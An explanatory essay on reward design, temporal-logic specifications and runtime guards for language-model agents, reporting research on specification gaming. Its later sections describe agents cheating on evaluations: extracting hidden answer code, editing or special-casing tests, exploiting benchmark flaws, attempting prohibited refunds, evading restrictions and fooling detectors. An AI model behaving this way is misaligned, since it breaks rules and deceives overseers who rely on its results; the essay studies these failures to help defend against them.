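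Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the failed ones 0.25 below. The algorithm rescales these differences, then makes everything the agent did in a successful attempt more likely and everything it did in a failed one less likely.

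Such a reward can depend on the whole history, so the argument about the corridor does not apply to it. For example, a grader can give 1 for "coffee, then office" and 0 for anything else. These rewards can therefore express temporally extended instructions, as long as the task ends and the grader receives the relevant events. The agent can also act on the history, because its input normally includes the transcript so far. When the transcript is too long for the model's input, the agent has to work from a summary, which may leave out a relevant event.

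Learning from such a reward is still difficult. If an attempt fails because of the 12th of 50 tool calls, the algorithm makes all 50 less likely. If the agent succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 99.2% of the time. Their rewards are then equal, so the agent learns nothing from them. Rewards for intermediate steps provide more information, but they can change which behaviour is best unless they have the potential-based form described earlier.

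Rules that apply throughout a task are a separate problem. If a customer-service agent issues a refund and only then verifies the customer's identity, a grader that compares the final database with the correct one gives the same reward as for the right order. To reward the right order, the grader must check the sequence of tool calls, so someone has to state the rule. Training with that reward makes violations rarer but does not eliminate them.

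### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that language-model agents can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts success half the time. This may differ greatly from how long the agent runs or how many steps it takes.

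| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR said in May that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so 12 hours is the latest usable estimate. METR does not consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Measured horizons also depend on whether attempts that cheat count as successes. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security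 Institute calculated that the horizon at 80% success was doubling every 4.2 months.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails at half of the tasks of that length, so it is not dependable on them. If its risk of failure were the same in every minute, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. The real curve may have a different shape, but a company that issues refunds needs a success rate closer to 99%. A horizon also measures only whether the agent completed the task, not whether it followed the rules while doing so.

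### "Verify identity before issuing a refund"

Because tool calls are discrete events that a program can record exactly, temporal logic suits them well. Let "verified" be true at a step where an identity check succeeds, and "refund" at a step where the agent calls the refund tool. The rule is

¬refund W verified.

Progression, the method of rewriting a formula after each step, distinguishes a conversation that follows the rule from one that breaks it.

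| Step | Passing trace | Remaining rule | Failing trace | Remaining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {order_lookup} | ¬refund W verified | {order_lookup} | ¬refund W verified |
| 2 | {verified} | true | {refund} | false |
| 3 | {refund} | true | {verified} | false |

In the failing trace, the check comes too late to repair the violation. A conversation without a refund also passes, so the agent doesn't need to verify a customer who only wants to know the opening hours. A program can prevent violations instead of recording them by adding each proposed call to the trace before the tool runs and blocking the call if it makes the rule false.

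After one successful identity check, the formula reduces to "true" for the rest of the conversation, so the agent may refund any order, including somebody else's. The rule needs to link the customer whose identity was checked to the owner of the order, which a plain proposition cannot do.

### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call an agent proposes against a set of rules. The rules can refer to the inputs of tool calls, the results of earlier calls and facts in the tools' databases. For example, a rule can allow the agent to look up an order only after an identity check has succeeded and identified the order's owner.

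1. It retrieves the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into first-order logic.
3. A solver determines whether any continuation of the record could satisfy all the rules.
4. If one could, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the language model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the agent gets an error message instead.

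If a model's weights are available, Agent-C can resume from the start of the rejected call. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows leaves the rules satisfiable. This guarantee is strong for prohibitions, provided the databases are accurate. It is weaker for duties such as "close every file you open", because the agent can always perform the missing action later. If the agent stops before doing so, Agent-C reports an error but cannot make it act.

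Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a customer service simulation with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which another language model plays the customer. The evaluation added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain. In one, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. The table compares agents with and without Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

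| Model and domain | Followed the policy, without Agent-C | Completed tasks, without → with | Harm in adversarial tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% |
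| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% | 5.9% |

With Agent-C, every agent always followed the policy and did no harm. This result is almost guaranteed, because the rules that Agent-C enforces encode the policy that the test checks. The completion rates are more informative, since blocking too much would lower them. The adversarial results are based on few cases, and 29.4% is five tasks out of 17. With Qwen3-32B, the checks and retries increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

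Blocking unsafe actions does not always leave an agent useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including another that used τ-bench. In that study, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. No one has replicated this result. The review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest rating for certainty.

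### Contracts and policies for single tasks

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) stays closer to LTLf and automata. Its propositions are fixed tests of a tool call or the session, such as "the agent has called this tool at most three times" or "this field matches the customer's stored identity". A contract consists of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee by the agent. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

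The same automaton can supervise an agent as it works and grade a finished transcript, but the two uses differ for duties. Under G(complaint → F reply), an unanswered complaint is still open while the conversation continues, so the program blocks nothing. If the conversation ends without a reply, the agent has failed. The robot controllers of 2007 could satisfy their formula by making its assumption false. When an assumption is broken beyond repair, this program instead blocks the agent's next action and records a failure of the environment. Xiao and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Sponsio Labs, report results competitive with language-model judges and far shorter delays per call.

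These rules suit an agent with one job. A general assistant should be able to send money when the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each request. That model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email that the agent reads later cannot influence the policy.

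A Sapien policy is a regular expression that describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions and may then send money only to a sender and in an amount listed among the past week's transactions. A program converts the expression into an automaton and denies any call that does not continue a permitted sequence. The agent may interleave the calls for two independent jobs in any order. If the user asks the agent to complete the items on a to-do list, the policy contains a gap, which the system fills once the agent has fetched the list. When a condition is too vague for code, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can include a yes-or-no question for a language model to answer.

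Tiffany and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls the agent completely, and checked whether each policy would permit any sequence of actions that achieves the attack. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62% to 85% on another with longer tasks. On the second benchmark, lists of permitted tools stopped about half as many. Agents under these policies completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones. The policies only restrict what an agent may do, so they cannot make it complete its task. A vague request also produces a broad policy, which may permit harmful calls.

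## 2016 to 2026: agents that score well without doing what was meant

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that it reflected the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

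Researchers call behaviour that satisfies the stated objective or score without doing what its designer meant specification gaming, or reward hacking. A public list and a DeepMind post (2020) have since collected many examples. The post treats the boat's points as a shaping reward, a hint that changed the optimal policy because it did not have the potential-based form. According to OpenAI, however, the points were the game's own score. This affects the remedy, because removing a bad hint leaves the true reward in place, whereas this game had no separate reward for racing.

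A 2022 theorem suggests that such mismatches are hard to avoid in principle. Suppose a designer cares about one reward but trains the agent on another. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the return on the training reward and lowers it on the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if the agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one is constant. The reason is that a return is the sum of the rewards for each thing the agent does, weighted by how often the agent does it.

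For example, suppose the designer values mopping a room at 3 and sweeping it at 1, but the training reward gives 2 for either, and resting is worth 0 on both scales. A robot that replaces ten moppings and two rests with twelve sweepings gains 4 in training reward but loses 18 in value to the designer. The theorem establishes that such a change exists, but not that an agent will find it or that the loss will be large.

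### How people write rewards

OpenAI used a score that somebody else had written, whereas Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed people writing their own reward functions. They recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning from four US universities. All but one were students, including 17 doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it became thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

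A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been enough, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added hints. For 53% of them, the optimal policy under their reward was not optimal for the task in every layout of the grid. Of the rewards, 83% worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

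One participant submitted these numbers:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The participant's rewards look sensible one at a time, but the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink for ever, which earns the agent 0.3 at most steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before becoming thirsty. Otherwise it has to walk back, losing 1 per step. Like 83% of the participants, this one had rated how good each state was, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole run. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up. The same mistake caused the loop at the coffee machine in the corridor.

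The participants also tended to fit the reward to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues examined 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, the ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 or 0.5. The study used one toy task and mostly students, and a professional with months to work on a reward might do better. However, most real tasks are much harder to describe, and in a separate survey 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

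Published rewards for self-driving cars have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, usually by writing to the researchers responsible. At least 13 of the 19 rewarded following rules of thumb, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or never changing lanes, although a good driver sometimes has to break them.

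Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information for the comparison, and seven of those gave the trip with the crash the higher return.

It is easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 10 for the progress it makes over a complete trip, and a crash costs 3. Crashing halfway is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, and staying parked is worth 0. If a crash costs 20, the failed trip is worth −15 and parking is better. But the reward still tolerates a great deal of risk. A car that completes a fraction p of its trips breaks even with a parked one when

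10p − 15(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.6. That is one crash for every one and a half completed trips. If a trip is 10 kilometres long, the car may crash every 20 kilometres before the reward favours leaving it parked. By the same calculation, the strictest of the nine published rewards would approve of a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, on a rough estimate of the latter. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where the standards of the road do not apply.)

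A designer may choose a mild penalty because an agent that drives badly at first may learn from a severe one that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. They analyzed which outcomes the reward functions rank higher, not how the trained cars drove. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than theirs, but considered some of their checks impractical to do by hand.

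### One agent and three time horizons

Language-model agents now game specifications often enough to interfere with measuring what they can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the task length at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated.

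| Runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The first measures what the model achieved within the rules, but a run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and the result is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

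METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions.

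The report also mentions incidents during OpenAI's internal use of the model, including attempts to get around restrictions. In other cases that became public in 2026, agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. A score for the finished task can miss such violations, just as it can miss that a refund was issued before the identity check.

### Coding tasks with a shortcut built in

METR had to examine runs to find the cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, designed tasks in which a passing score proves that the agent cheated. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the descriptions. In one task, the right answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. They instructed the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the two conflicted, so an agent that follows the instructions scores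 zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the real software repair tasks when one test was altered and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles with one altered test. The researchers also changed the conditions to see what reduced the cheating.

| Change | Tasks (with contradictory tests) | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Short puzzles | 92% → 1% |
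| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Software repairs | 66% → 54% |
| An option to stop and refer the task to a person | Software repairs | 54% → 9% |

The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests from the agents nearly eliminated successful cheating but also made them do worse on ordinary tasks. Language models that read the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the repairs.

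Impossible tasks leave an agent no honest way to score, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work. In two experiments from 2026, the agent could also earn its score honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents multi-step tasks in which they could skip a check or tamper with the evaluation. The rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero that did not have the same reinforcement learning. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts removed most of the cheating, lowering the rate by 5.7 percentage points, without making the agents less successful.

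*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks with flaws that let a program score well without learning anything general, such as test data that overlap with the training data. Five of seven agents exploited the flaws in more than half of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but it ran no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. Its rate in the other 79 was 46.8%. A prompt about the validity of the results lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

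The range from 0% to 76% comes from different models on different tasks, so it can't be used to rank the models. Instructions had a large effect on short puzzles but a small one elsewhere, so they are an unreliable remedy. Closing off the shortcut worked better, but this is only possible once someone knows the shortcut exists.

### A formula for the boat race

*Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) gives specification gaming as its reason for stating a robot's mission in temporal logic. Alechina and Logan likewise list less reward gaming among the benefits of declarative specifications. They discuss a simplified boat race on a track with four arrow tiles. The boat earns 3 whenever it enters a tile in the direction of the arrow, and it learns to move back and forth over a single tile. They propose a formula with four clauses, one for each tile. The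 first is

G(up → X(¬up U right)).

After the boat passes "up", it must pass "right" before it passes "up" again. The other clauses likewise require it to pass "down" before repeating "right", "left" before repeating "down", and "up" before repeating "left". The reward encouraged the boat to shuttle back and forth over one tile, but doing so violates the formula.

The four clauses allow two other behaviors. Each clause is an implication, so a boat that never moves satisfies all four. A boat that sails round the track backwards also satisfies them, under either definition of "up". If "up" is true only when the boat enters the tile in the arrow's direction, a backward lap triggers none of the clauses. If "up" is true whenever the boat is on the tile, backward laps produce the trace up, left, down, right, up, and so on, which still has a "right" between any two "ups".

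Adding F up rules out the idle boat. Under the first meaning of "up", it also forces the boat to keep racing in the right direction. Under the second meaning, the formula must also forbid the boat from visiting "down" or "left" between "up" and "right", and the other clauses need similar additions.

### Requests that never come

The idle boat satisfies its formula vacuously, meaning that part of the formula plays no role in making it true. The standard example is "every request is eventually answered":

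G(request → F answered).

An office robot can satisfy this by answering requests or by switching off the intercom.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measures how often a trained agent succeeds in this way. In one example, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. If it visits a square called "act", it must later visit one called "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves, one through both squares and one that avoids "act". A report of success rates would not distinguish them. Bacchiani's test replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the clause

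G(act → F reset) into G ¬act.

The path that avoids "act" still satisfies the altered formula, so "reset" did not affect whether that path satisfied the original. The clause did matter for the path through both squares, which fails the altered formula.

Applying the test to many successful runs gives a vacuity score. If "reset" mattered in 30 of 100 successful runs, the score is 70%. Bacchiani compares this score with the lowest that any comparably successful policy could have. If the lowest is also 70%, the agent had no better option in that environment. If it is 0%, training produced a vacuous policy even though a non-vacuous one was available.

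An agent that scores well because an instruction's condition never arises may still be doing what was meant. A robot told to mop up whenever it spills something should ideally never spill anything. The formula for that instruction has the same shape as the one about requests, so a program can report that the clause did not affect the score, but a person has to decide whether that is a good outcome.

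A system can also escape its task by making an assumption about its surroundings fail, as the robot did when it blocked a door to be excused from delivering the mail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win as long as no player gets injured, and then injures one. In the paper's formal example, the system must grant every request at the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before it has been granted. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request, either a second one arrives before the first is granted or none ever arrives, and both break an assumption. A designer can look for this fault in advance by checking whether the surroundings could meet the assumptions whatever the system does, which they could not in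 this example.

### Clean once, or clean for good

The instruction "get the room clean" might be written as F clean, which requires the room to be clean at only one moment. A robot could satisfy this formula by sweeping the floor and then emptying its dustbin onto the carpet. F G clean requires the room to be clean from some point on.

| Trace | F clean | F G clean | G F clean |
|---|---|---|---|
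| Clean at step 5 and dirty for ever after | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Clean and dirty in turn, for ever | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| Clean from step 5 on | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Under F clean ("eventually clean"), the agent has no reason to undo its work or to protect it. If muddy wheels make its next task faster, it will use them. A reward for each time the room becomes clean is worse, because the agent can then get more reward by making the room dirty and cleaning it again.

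F G clean is not always the right correction. In a building where people walk in with wet shoes, a robot may be able to satisfy it only by keeping them out. A requirement to clean up whenever dirt appears, such as G(dirty → F clean), suits such a building better, but a robot can satisfy it vacuously by making sure its sensor never reports dirt.

### A detector that the agent can fool

A formula refers to the world only through labels. If "clean" is true when a camera sees no dirt, a robot can satisfy even F G clean by turning the camera to the wall. Detector errors that occur with a fixed probability at each step are a milder problem than errors the robot can seek out. Suppose the camera wrongly reports a clean room from one position in a thousand. A robot that moves at random rarely benefits from this, but one that has learned the position can go there every time. The error rate that engineers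 measure before training therefore doesn't limit how often the trained robot will exploit errors.

In the coding experiments, the tests are the detector, and "the tests pass" is the label that should mean "the program works". A formula can add a condition on how the agent gets there:

F tests_pass ∧ G ¬tests_changed.

Zhong and colleagues tried something equivalent by making the tests read-only. This worked particularly well with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by changing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also cheated in ways the restriction did not prevent, such as recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

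### What a designer can check before training

Defenders of formulas can reply that a designer can find many of these faults before training begins by reading the formula, running it on example traces and checking it for vacuity. Some faults are easier to find this way than others.

| Check | Requests prevented | Goal undone | Detector fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the formula | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
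| Testing it on traces | If a trace without requests is among them | If a trace with a relapse is among them | No |
| Checking for vacuity | Yes | No | No |

Reading the formula is the weakest check, since Siu and colleagues found that people often misjudge formal specifications. To check it with traces, the designer writes down a few runs, decides which are acceptable, and has a program test whether those same runs satisfy the formula. Three runs are always worth including: one in which nothing happens, one in which the agent succeeds and then undoes its success, and one in which events occur in the wrong order. These would have exposed the idle boat, the dustbin and the backward laps. A method like Roy and Huang's can also search for revealing traces automatically.

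The vacuity check replaces a part of the formula with "false", as in Bacchiani's test, and looks for a run that satisfies the result. Replacing "answered" gives G ¬request, which any run without requests satisfies, so the program issues a warning. With a model of the building, the program could also determine whether the robot can produce such a run. The designer might respond with G intercom_on. Replacing "clean" in F clean gives a formula that no run satisfies, so the check gives no warning about F clean. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) cites work on detecting vacuity from as early as 2001.

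*Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) uses the word for a different fault, a requirement that the others already imply. For example, ¬lab U delivered adds nothing to G ¬lab ∧ F delivered. Such a requirement is harmless, but it may be a sign that its author meant something else.

None of these checks can find a fooled detector, because they all start from the labels. If the camera faces the wall, every step is labelled "clean" and the trace is still valid. The designer has to test the labelling function itself, on both ordinary scenes and scenes that an agent might create, or use a second detector that the agent cannot reach. The hidden tests in *ImpossibleBench* served as a second detector of this kind.

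Numerical rewards can also be tested on traces, as in the comparison of the parked car with the crashed one. The advantage of a formula is that a program can search all possible traces for a counterexample, and the verdict doesn't depend on a set of weights.

### A wrong objective, or a right one badly learned

An agent may also fail to do what was meant even when its objective is correct. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned a behavior that matched the objective only in training.

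Knox and colleagues describe a test that helps tell the two cases apart. The tester changes the run that went wrong as little as possible into one the designer would have wanted, then compares the scores of the two runs.

| Case | Score of the actual run, compared with the intended one | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Boat circling in the lagoon | Higher | Objective |
| Robot that switches off the intercom | Equal | Objective |
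| Agent that runs past the coin | Lower | Learning |

Knox and colleagues object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for cases like the boat, because the terms imply that the agent is at fault when it correctly optimised a flawed objective. A better reward formula can correct the first two cases but not the third, where the agent needed training levels with the coin in different places.

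It is harder to establish whether a particular clause influenced what an agent learned. Bacchiani proves that weakening the clause, training again and comparing the two policies can be misleading, because the same policy may be optimal under both versions. For instance, the path that avoids "act" is optimal with and without the clause about "reset". If the second agent takes the other path, it may only have broken a tie differently.

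Outsiders usually cannot apply the comparison of scores to commercial language models, because they don't know what the training rewarded. METR counted cheating as failure, so an honest solution always scored at least as well as cheating. The models may have learned to cheat from earlier rewards that didn't distinguish between the two. Gui (2026) takes this view in *Coding or Cheating?*, after finding that nearly every coding model tested on 20 hard tasks tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it.

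Ordinary mistakes also make reward hacking harder to count. A program that passes the tests the agent can see but fails the hidden ones may exploit the visible tests, or it may contain a bug. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore has another language model inspect each such program for signs of deliberate exploitation before counting it as reward hacking. It calculates the rate only among programs that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model too weak to pass any of them would have a reward hacking rate of zero.
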